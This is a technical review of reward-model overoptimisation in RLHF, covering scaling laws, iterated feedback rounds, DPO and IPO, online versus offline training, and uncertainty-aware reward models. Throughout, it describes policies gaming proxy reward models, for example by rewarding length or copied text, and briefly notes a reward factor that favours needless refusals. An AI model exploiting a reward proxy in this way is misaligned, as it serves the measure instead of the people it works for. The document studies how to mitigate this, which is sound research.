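Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this distance. Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-weight reward model from InstructGPT, labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

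They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights stay unchanged. The policy generates n answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The curves plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain the square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A small change to the policy usually changes its reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the size. Reward should therefore rise in proportion to d at first. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

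Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. In both formulas, α represents the steady gain from moving further away from it, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. They chose these formulas by trial and note that the second probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They proposed the first using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores for n up to 60,000.

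The true score peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The table uses made-up values, with α fixed at 1, to show how much the peak depends on β.

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gain in true score at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
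| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

A modest decrease in β moves the peak much farther out. Training past the peak is wasteful at first and eventually makes the policy worse than it was at the start, even though the proxy's score keeps rising.

### Size, data and the number of rounds

Larger reward models had a lower β. In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost the same at every size, so larger models helped almost entirely by making the peak later and higher.

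More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the policy's gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also studied the role of data, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their scaling law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

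A 6-billion-weight policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-weight one because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It only kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending training early would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

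Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a proxy misleads, two of which correspond roughly to the terms of the formula: noise to the α term and extrapolation to the β term. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise with the same spread as the true score, and both are normally distributed, the true score rises only half as much as the proxy's. Noise of this kind doesn't make the true score fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

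New comparisons of the policy's latest answers should reduce the second problem. Gao and colleagues estimated by how much. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that α and β never change and distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Repetition therefore adds βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the gain is 1.8 after one round, 3.0 with two rounds and 4.3 with four. The estimate cannot hold for every k. If developers could also increase the total distance d, the highest possible gain would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as though each reward model were as useful as the first. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and left tests of its assumptions to future work.

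Experiments of this kind cannot measure a further gap, between what people choose and what they want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. A person may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, as the labellers who preferred copied summaries did.

### Continuous collection in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues had already tried repeating reward and policy training with GPT-2. They refitted the reward model 19 times during policy training, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labellers' answers collected so far. Three quarters of the comparisons due after training began were due by the halfway point. Training paused if the labellers fell behind.

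For comparison, they also trained policies with the same number of labels collected offline, entirely from the original language model's answers. Labellers then judged the two kinds of policy against each other:

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
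| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the detailed results give 64%. The loop made a clear difference to summaries, for which the offline policy often wrote inaccurate text, but none to style. A reward model for happiness needs few labels, and it may also remain valid for the policy's new answers, since happy text looks much the same whatever its source.

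The results for summaries are less certain than they look, because training runs varied a lot and the researchers could not afford to repeat them. For example, labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred the policy trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases, probably because of chance differences between the two runs.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting data during training was hard. Data collection, reward fitting and reinforcement learning all ran together, so a bug in one stopped the other two, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Quality control was also harder, because by the time the labelling company noticed that a worker was careless, that worker's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers partly blame this arrangement for their failure to notice that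 labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

They recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead. A developer collects a batch from the current policy, trains a reward model on it, freezes that model, and trains the policy before collecting the next batch. This gives the developer time to check the labels and allows work on one component at a time. Later work calls this iterative RLHF. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines it by its large batches and infrequent policy updates, which it attributes to the cost of updating a language model.

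### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, repeated reward and policy training with a 52-billion-weight model. They had evidence that a fixed reward model would become unreliable as policy training continued. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy's answers similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The researchers thought the cause was a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers.

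A policy trained to score highly is a convenient source of such answers. Bai and colleagues therefore had contractors chat with their best policy and choose between its replies. They added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch, updating the models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they gave contractors several versions of the policy at once.

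The helpfulness data came from three sources:

| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model on unseen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The model before any reward training | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

The falling accuracy is partly a sign of success, because good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones.

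Contractors clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data. Those policies had also learned from about 20% more comparisons and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy using the 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources, with identical settings. Contractors clearly preferred the second, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, however, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needed only one earlier reward model. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their contractors got better during the project, which would have improved the later data.

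Meta collected far more comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), its family of openly released language models. Contractors supplied over a million in 14 weekly batches, and each new version of the chat model provided answers for them to compare in later batches. The batches generally grew as Meta hired more contractors and they became faster at the work.

The comparisons also grew harder. The share of pairs that contractors rated as nearly equal rose dramatically, while the share in which they rated one answer significantly better fell. Harder comparisons mean that each round needs more judgements for a given gain. If people prefer a new kind of answer 75% of the time, 16 judgements are enough to put the expected result two standard errors above an even split. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes 400.

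Unlike Christiano and colleagues, neither company trained the policy while people answered, and both kept the reward model fixed within each round. With 14 batches, Meta also updated its reward model less often than Christiano and colleagues, who refit theirs throughout training.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

In 2023, Rafailov and co-authors introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model and usually without new comparisons too. It starts from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues give for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

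π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here ρ is the starting model, and β is again the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. It is impossible to compute in practice, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

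The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Let A be the answer that the person chose and B the other one, and let

h = log(π(A | x)/ρ(A | x)) − log(π(B | x)/ρ(B | x)).

This h is the extent to which training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the other's. The probability of the person's choice is then σ(βh), and the comparison loss becomes

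L = −Σ log σ(βh).

Gradient descent on this loss adjusts the policy itself. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one in proportion to 1 − σ(βh), so the most surprising human choices produce the largest updates, as they do when training a reward model. The developer needs a fixed set of comparisons and the starting model. The policy doesn't need to generate answers during training, and there is no reinforcement learning to tune.

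DPO keeps the first of the two changes, since it uses gradient descent on a comparison loss to find a single best fit. Its usual form drops the second.

### The trouble with near-certain preferences

Azar and co-authors objected to DPO later in 2023. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so the best fit has an infinite h, like the runaway weight in the opening section's example, and the policy never produces B. The strength of the penalty makes no difference, because βh can grow without limit however large β is. The starting model therefore has no influence on the final result, even though DPO was meant to find a compromise between it and the comparisons.

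Unanimous data are common because most pairs receive only one judgement. A single answer looks like a certain preference even if the next person would have disagreed. With a separate reward model, a single pass through the data keeps the scores finite, and the KL penalty then limits the policy. In DPO, the only protection is to stop training the policy early.

Azar and co-authors proposed a different loss, called IPO, which penalises the squared distance between h and a fixed target c:

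L = Σ (h − c)².

Once h reaches c, raising it further increases the loss. A smaller target keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The table shows where h ends up under each loss if enough people judge the same pair, using β = 0.1 for DPO and c = 5 for IPO.

| Share of people who prefer A | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
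| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

Training has multiplied the odds of A against B by about 150 at h = 5 and by about 59,000 at h = 11. Going from 99% agreement to unanimity changes the ideal policy without limit under DPO but hardly changes it under IPO.

Over-optimisation also persists when the reward model is removed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge policies trained with DPO and similar methods. They found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

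### New answers without new comparisons

DPO on fixed data leaves out two things that the full loop provides, and "online" can refer to either:

| Method | Policy trains on its own new answers | People compare new answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | No | No |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | Yes | No |
| RLHF in repeated rounds | Yes | Yes, between rounds |

In theory, DPO and RLHF with a frozen reward model should reach the same policy if the policy network can represent the ideal policy and the comparisons cover every answer the policy might write. Real data cover very few of those answers. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the data, so training can raise the probability of some other answer without directly affecting the loss. In RLHF, the policy will sometimes write that answer during training, and the reward model and KL penalty will then apply to it, although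 the reward model may score it wrongly.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested how much this matters. A gold model with 11 billion weights relabelled four public data sets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies learned directly from those comparisons. The online policies wrote new answers throughout training, and a smaller preference model picked the better of each pair. This model was trained on the same comparisons, so the online policies had no extra information about the gold model's preferences. Both kinds of policy used the IPO loss.

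The online policies still did better. At the same KL divergence, they generally won more often against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four data sets, especially for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online ones, so tuning does not explain the difference. However, they did not give both methods the same amount of computing, and the online method needs more.

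Both kinds of policy improved and then got worse, as in Gao's experiments. Generating new answers made better use of the original comparisons, but the preference model still became less accurate as the online policy moved away from them.

To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved everything an online policy had written, with the preference model's labels, and trained an offline policy on it. Training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run. Training on the same answers in random order helped very little on three of the four data sets. Timing seems to matter, because an answer is most useful while the policy is still likely to write it. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that training still works when the answers are slightly out of date.

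Policies trained offline improved only slightly on the starting model, even when their training pairs contained better answers, written by a fully trained online policy. The theory predicts that they should outperform the policy that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes that the data include every possible answer. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one answer in each pair.

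They also found that predicting preferences and writing good answers are different skills. One can use a policy to predict choices by calculating h for a pair. Offline policies correctly predicted 60% to 70% of the choices in the original data this way, and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers. The probability of the chosen answers even fell during offline training, because the loss only requires the probability of the rejected answers to fall further. The probability lost by both goes to other answers, which may never have been judged.

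The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion weights. It also depended on the loss. When the researchers trained policies only to imitate the better answer in each pair, offline training did about as well as online training on the chat data, and shuffled online data generally worked about as well as online training. These models are much smaller than today's, and the human judges are simulated, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models or real human judges.

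Tang and colleagues do not conclude that DPO must do worse. A developer can collect new comparisons from a DPO-trained policy and train it again, which restores the second change without a separate reward model.

### Four rounds in simulation

Bai's experiment showed that a mixture including newer comparisons can help, but not how many rounds are worthwhile or how best to connect them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using models small enough to train many times. The policy had 410 million weights and the reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion weights provided the preferences in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning. They ran nearly every version of the experiment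 with eight random seeds.

Repetition made the reward models more reliable. With each round, the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score narrowed, and the policy reached higher gold scores. After the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores beyond that divergence.

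For most methods the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Proxy and gold scores also began to diverge again whenever a policy moved far from the answers in the latest comparisons. Each new reward model therefore lets the policy train safely over a wider but still limited range of answers.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training data for each new reward model. Using all the comparisons so far worked best, with the greatest advantage at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, gave lower scores. Both still did much better than the first round, even though their reward models were trained on no more data, so the source of the answers mattered as well as their number. A Bayesian would also keep the old comparisons, but fitting the reward model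 then takes more computation every round.

Wolf's small first round probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping comparisons from every round. It had only 1,000 comparisons, and reward models in Gao's experiments learned little from fewer than 2,000. The threshold may differ between the two set-ups, but collecting 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy might have brought some of the same gains without repeating reward and policy training.

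The other important choice was where each round's policy should start. Returning to the original model every time, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the most robust option. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because a policy that had exploited one reward model kept the bad behavior it had learned, and its answers had become too uniform for later training to change much. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold score never rose above zero, despite better reward models. Starting partway between the original model and the latest policy gave steady improvement over the rounds but could not correct the policies that had gone furthest wrong.

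Gao's estimate of the value of repetition assumes that each round starts with the policy from the previous round, but this approach failed in Wolf's experiments. Restarting from the initial policy avoids carrying over mistakes, but it discards earlier training and limits how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point. The useful product of each round is then its comparisons, which help train the next reward model.

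Wolf and colleagues also tried to reuse the earlier reward models instead of the earlier data. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or gave the policy the lowest score any model assigned. With 70 million weights, none of these methods did clearly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

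## Restoring uncertainty to language reward models

New comparisons correct a reward model only after a policy has begun to exploit it. With a measure of epistemic uncertainty, a developer could act earlier, either by lowering the reward for answers whose quality the comparisons leave in doubt or by asking people about those answers first. Researchers have tried both with language models, mostly using ensembles or a posterior over the weights in a small part of the network.

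### Penalising disagreement

Suppose three reward models, trained separately on the same comparisons, each score an answer. One cautious rule uses the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Another uses their mean minus λ times their standard deviation, where the developer chooses λ. The table applies both rules to three invented answers, with λ = 1.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus standard deviation |
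|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a familiar style | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B, in an unfamiliar style | 0.5, 3.0, 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C, padded with needless detail | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A policy trained on the mean score would learn to prefer B to A, while both cautious rules rank A higher. The lowest score comes from a single model, so it tends to fall as the ensemble grows. The penalty uses all the scores but adds a setting to tune.

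Coste and co-authors (2023) stated their conclusion in their title, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein and co-authors reported later that year that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble share errors. Answer C shows how this can happen. If longer answers usually won in the comparisons, all three models may have learned to reward length, and neither rule can detect a mistake that all three make.

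Disagreement between reward models can also overstate uncertainty, because training on comparisons doesn't fix each model's zero point. If one model scores a pair of answers at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 6 and 5, they agree completely about the preference, but their scores for each answer differ by 5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, follows Eisenstein and co-authors in adding a penalty on (r(x, A) + r(x, B))², which keeps each pair's scores centred near zero. *RewardUQ* says that people often overlook this step.

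An ensemble of full-sized reward models multiplies training compute and storage by the number of members. Smaller ensembles share one language model and vary only a small part of it. One way is to add several small networks, called heads, which each compute a reward from the same features. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% of the original number.

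Members that share so much may end up too similar, so the ETH researchers add an optional penalty that pulls each member back towards its own random starting weights. In the one-weight example from the opening section, every model ended at w = 0.675 after two answers because the penalty was centred on zero. If the penalty is instead (w − w₀)²/2, where w₀ is the model's own starting weight, models that start at −1, 0 and 1 end at 0, 0.67 and 1.40. Their standard deviation is 0.70, compared with zero under the ordinary penalty and 0.83 for the posterior.

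### A posterior over a small set of weights

The Laplace approximation, the normal distribution that Chu and Ghahramani fitted around their best estimate, can measure uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Researchers apply the approximation to only some of a language model's weights to keep the covariance matrix manageable. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) applies it to the weights of a LoRA adapter. Even for the single adapter described above, the covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries, so it still needs to be simplified further.

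The last layer is easier. As in Bayesian REX, a frozen network turns each answer into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum w · z. With a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each weight, the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix is

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the sum is over the comparisons, and p is the predicted probability of the answer that the person gave. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is then

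u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

Each comparison adds information about the features in which its two answers differ, and it adds most when the model could not predict the result.

For example, suppose there are two features and λ = 1. People have judged 100 pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second, and the model assigns probability 0.5 to each result. The diagonal entries of H are then 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 for the first feature and 1 for the second. An answer with only the first feature gets a standard deviation of 0.20, and an answer with only the second gets 1. A penalty proportional to u would therefore discourage the second answer five times as strongly as the first, a distinction the KL penalty does not make.

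The factor p(1 − p) changes whenever the weights do, so Das and co-authors leave it out. This lets them add new comparisons to H without recalculating the whole sum. The ETH researchers adopt the same shortcut, which treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as the formula implies. In the example, it reduces the first standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10.

### Sparse, non-negative rewards

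Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replaced the final layer with one that has a distribution for every quantity in it. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) describes each answer by 1,024 factors and computes

r(x, y) = Σ θₖΦₖ.

Here θₖ is the strength of factor k in the answer, and Φₖ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Both must be zero or greater, and the prior and the network's design push most of them close to zero. Duan and colleagues intend θ to capture the ambiguity of individual judgements and Φ to capture epistemic uncertainty. They hope that sparse weights will suppress features such as length that merely accompany good answers.

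They fit these distributions by variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution until it approximates the posterior. The language model outputs a shape k and a scale λ for each θ, and the program draws

θ = λ(−log(1 − u))^(1/k),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, k = 2 and u = 0.5, the strength is 0.83. The formula lets gradient descent calculate how a change in λ or k would have changed the draw. The loss is the comparison loss plus η times the KL divergence between the fitted distributions and their priors, with η = 0.00001 in most experiments.

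That setting is far from a standard Bayesian one for θ. When the comparison loss is averaged over the data, the standard formula weights the divergence for θ by 1 and the divergence for Φ by one over the number of comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons, the second weight is 0.000025, similar to the value that Duan and colleagues use. But their prior for θ is 100,000 times weaker than the formula requires, so the fitted distributions may be very different from a true posterior.

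The reward models had two billion weights each and were trained on 40,000 recorded comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a data set the paper describes as human preferences. The table shows accuracy for the first of two base models. InfoRM limits how much information about each answer the reward model keeps.

| Reward model | Unseen Unified-Feedback pairs | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
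| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of three Bradley-Terry models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM did much better than the ordinary model and the ensemble, and somewhat better than InfoRM on three of the four tests. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. The gain was much smaller for a strong eight-billion-parameter reward model, whose RewardBench accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.6%.

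The comparison is not entirely fair, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, was five times the baselines' rate for the small BNRM models and ten times for the large one. This difference may account for some of the improvement and faster learning that Duan and colleagues report.

They also tested whether BNRM was less biased towards longer answers. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12, down from 0.49 for the ordinary model. But BNRM still usually chose the wrong answer. Its accuracy on this set was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model and 50% for random guessing.

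Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to interpret BNRM's factors, and it linked one of the most heavily weighted to poor handling of safety, such as a reply that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. People can inspect such a factor more easily than an ordinary hidden unit, but because its weight is positive, it raises the score of the needless refusal. No factor can lower a score, since the weights are all non-negative. BNRM can therefore mark a bad answer down only by giving it less of other factors.

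### Policies trained on the new reward

A best-of-n test with up to 405 answers per prompt used a seven-billion-parameter reward model to simulate human preferences. As n increased, the answers BNRM chose stayed closer to the simulated preferences than those the ordinary model chose.

Duan and colleagues then trained two eight-billion-weight policies against a BNRM reward and tested them on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They report average gains over the starting policies of 12.2 and 6.6 points. The individual scores they list give smaller averages:

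| Policy | Average before training | Average after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.3 | 0.2 |

Nearly all the first policy's gain comes from two question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy on one of them, TriviaQA, rose from 33% to 72%. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods produced a higher average than BNRM.

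People judged only the first policy. Two experts compared its answers with the starting policy's on 50 prompts. Across both experts, the trained policy won 51% of the judgements, tied 18% and lost 31%. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but the starting policy had no reward training in this experiment, so an ordinary reward model might have brought a similar gain.

BNRM adds little computation, with training taking 4.18 hours instead of 3.88 for a two-billion-weight model and 11.86 instead of 11.70 for an eight-billion-weight one. Duan and colleagues do not report that any developer has adopted it for a released model. Their experiments provide little evidence about the value of uncertainty itself. The reward is the product of factors and weights, with no deduction for answers whose reward has a wide distribution, so the benefits may come from sparsity alone.

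### Choosing comparisons for language models

Early results for the second use of uncertainty were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble on resampled comparisons and found that choosing new comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement did not beat choosing them at random. This agrees with the 2017 and 2018 Atari results, and with later results on some robot tasks, where the uncertainty rules gave no benefit. The problem may be worse with language models, because ensemble members that start from the same pre-trained network already share most of their features.

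*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) had more success. It used an ensemble of small heads on a language model's features to choose comparisons, which reduced the number needed. A crude ensemble's failure therefore does not rule out active query selection for language.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) instead applies the Laplace approximation to the final layer of a language reward model. That layer has about 512 weights, so the covariance matrix has about 262,000 entries and takes up roughly a megabyte.

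Their program starts with a set of candidate answers to a prompt. It picks one of them by Thompson sampling, as in the exoskeleton work, then chooses a rival by combining two scores:

- The first score favours strong rivals. If three candidates have predicted scores of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax rule gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the rule's temperature setting changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.
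- The second score favours rivals for which the predicted probability of winning varies most across the posterior.

The program rescales the two scores to make them comparable, then weights the first by α and the second by 1 − α. With α = 0, it selects the comparisons with the most uncertainty under the posterior, which could include comparisons between a good answer and a strange one that no trained policy would produce. Including the first score focuses more of the questions on answers that could matter to the policy.

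Cercola and colleagues first tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem whose lowest point lies in a long, curved valley. The program had to find this point using only comparisons between positions. The function's values determined which position was better, so no human judgement was involved. The researchers compared the method with a Gaussian process, and both had a limit of 10 hours.

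| Number of dimensions | Gaussian process | Neural reward with Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Completed 850 comparisons on average | Used its full budget; final error 44% lower |
| 5 | Used more comparisons to reach its final error | Reached the same error 200 comparisons earlier |
| 10 | Ran out of memory after 650 comparisons | Completed all 4,000 comparisons |
| 50 | Infeasible | Still improving after 10 hours |

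These results show that a posterior over one layer avoids the growing computation that a Gaussian process requires. They don't measure how much active selection of comparisons helped, because both methods used it. A separate two-dimensional test required fewer comparisons with α = 0.5 than with either extreme.

For their language experiments, Cercola and colleagues used a model with only 70 million weights and a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. They report better results than ordinary RLHF with the same number of comparisons. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about today's language models, whose features and errors may be very different.

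### Four methods compared

Most studies of uncertainty in language rewards test a single method, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the method or from the setting. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same procedure:

| Method | Source of uncertainty | Changes to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks, each with two layers of 128 units | None |
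| Ensemble of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16 | Small corrections throughout |
| DPO with dropout | 20 predictions, each with a random part of the last features switched off | Fine-tuned as a policy |
| Bayesian last layer | Laplace approximation over the final weights | None |

The ETH researchers trained the reward models on three public sets of recorded comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and collected no new human answers. The first set, UltraFeedback, consists of feedback from AI systems. The researchers then tested the reward models on RewardBench.

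Each method gives every answer a range of plausible rewards. The ETH researchers call a prediction confident if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. Let a be the overall accuracy, T the share of all predictions that are correct and confident, and F the share that are wrong and confident. Their main score is

T / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Suppose a model predicts 80% of comparisons correctly. If it is confident about half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its wrong ones, T is 0.40, F is 0.02 and the score is 0.42. An always-confident model with the same accuracy has T = 0.80 and F = 0.20, and scores 0.40. The second model provides no useful information about uncertainty, yet scores nearly as high. If its accuracy rose to 90%, it would score 0.62. A high ranking can therefore come largely from better predictions, as the ETH researchers partly acknowledge when they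 discuss the score's trade-offs.

The test for confidence also ignores any error that the two reward estimates share. Two nearly identical answers in an unfamiliar style may both have very uncertain rewards, but the posterior can still give high probability to a small difference between them. The Gaussian process methods used the variance of this difference to choose questions. Comparing two separate ranges discards that information and can overstate the model's uncertainty about the difference.

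The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, which had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. When they started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the language model.

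This result supports last-layer posteriors as a practical addition to an existing reward model, but the prior does not incorporate the earlier 26 million comparisons. As in Bayesian REX, the posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the features.

Calibration differed less between methods. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was usually within 0.1, and the ends of the predicted ranges were usually off by less than 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of heads on a general-purpose model with 32 billion weights, which gave much less reliable ranges. The main score improved less and less as models grew, which the ETH researchers attribute to overconfidence.

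The two methods that leave the language model unchanged also took little enough compute to test on models with up to 32 billion weights, while the other two were limited to 4 billion. The ETH researchers trained no policies, so the ranking does not show which method would best prevent over-optimisation. A method that is well calibrated on RewardBench may be poorly calibrated on the answers that a policy finds after thousands of training steps. The researchers released their software but do not report that a developer has adopted any of the four methods.

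### A posterior from examples supplied at use

All these methods learn one set of preferences during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces the Variational In-Context Reward Model (ICRM), which lets the user change the preferences later by supplying examples. The model takes several comparisons as input, along with the answer it scores. A user who wants short answers could supply pairs in which the shorter answer won, and the weights would stay the same.

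For each answer, the model outputs a utility u and an evidence value s. Let μ = σ(u_A − u_B), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. A second quantity, τ, increases with the two evidence values. The model's belief about the true probability of preferring A is then a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance

μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1).

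If μ = 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.25 when τ = 2 and 0.09 when τ = 20. The prediction is the same in both cases, but further evidence should move it more when τ = 2.

Training combines a comparison loss with a KL penalty that pulls the belief towards a uniform distribution, under which every probability is equally plausible. With N examples, the penalty has weight λ/N. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for one pair is lowest at

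τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the best μ is 0.917 after one example and 0.988 after eight. It never reaches 1, so a unanimous answer cannot drive the scores to infinity, whereas it can under the plain comparison loss.

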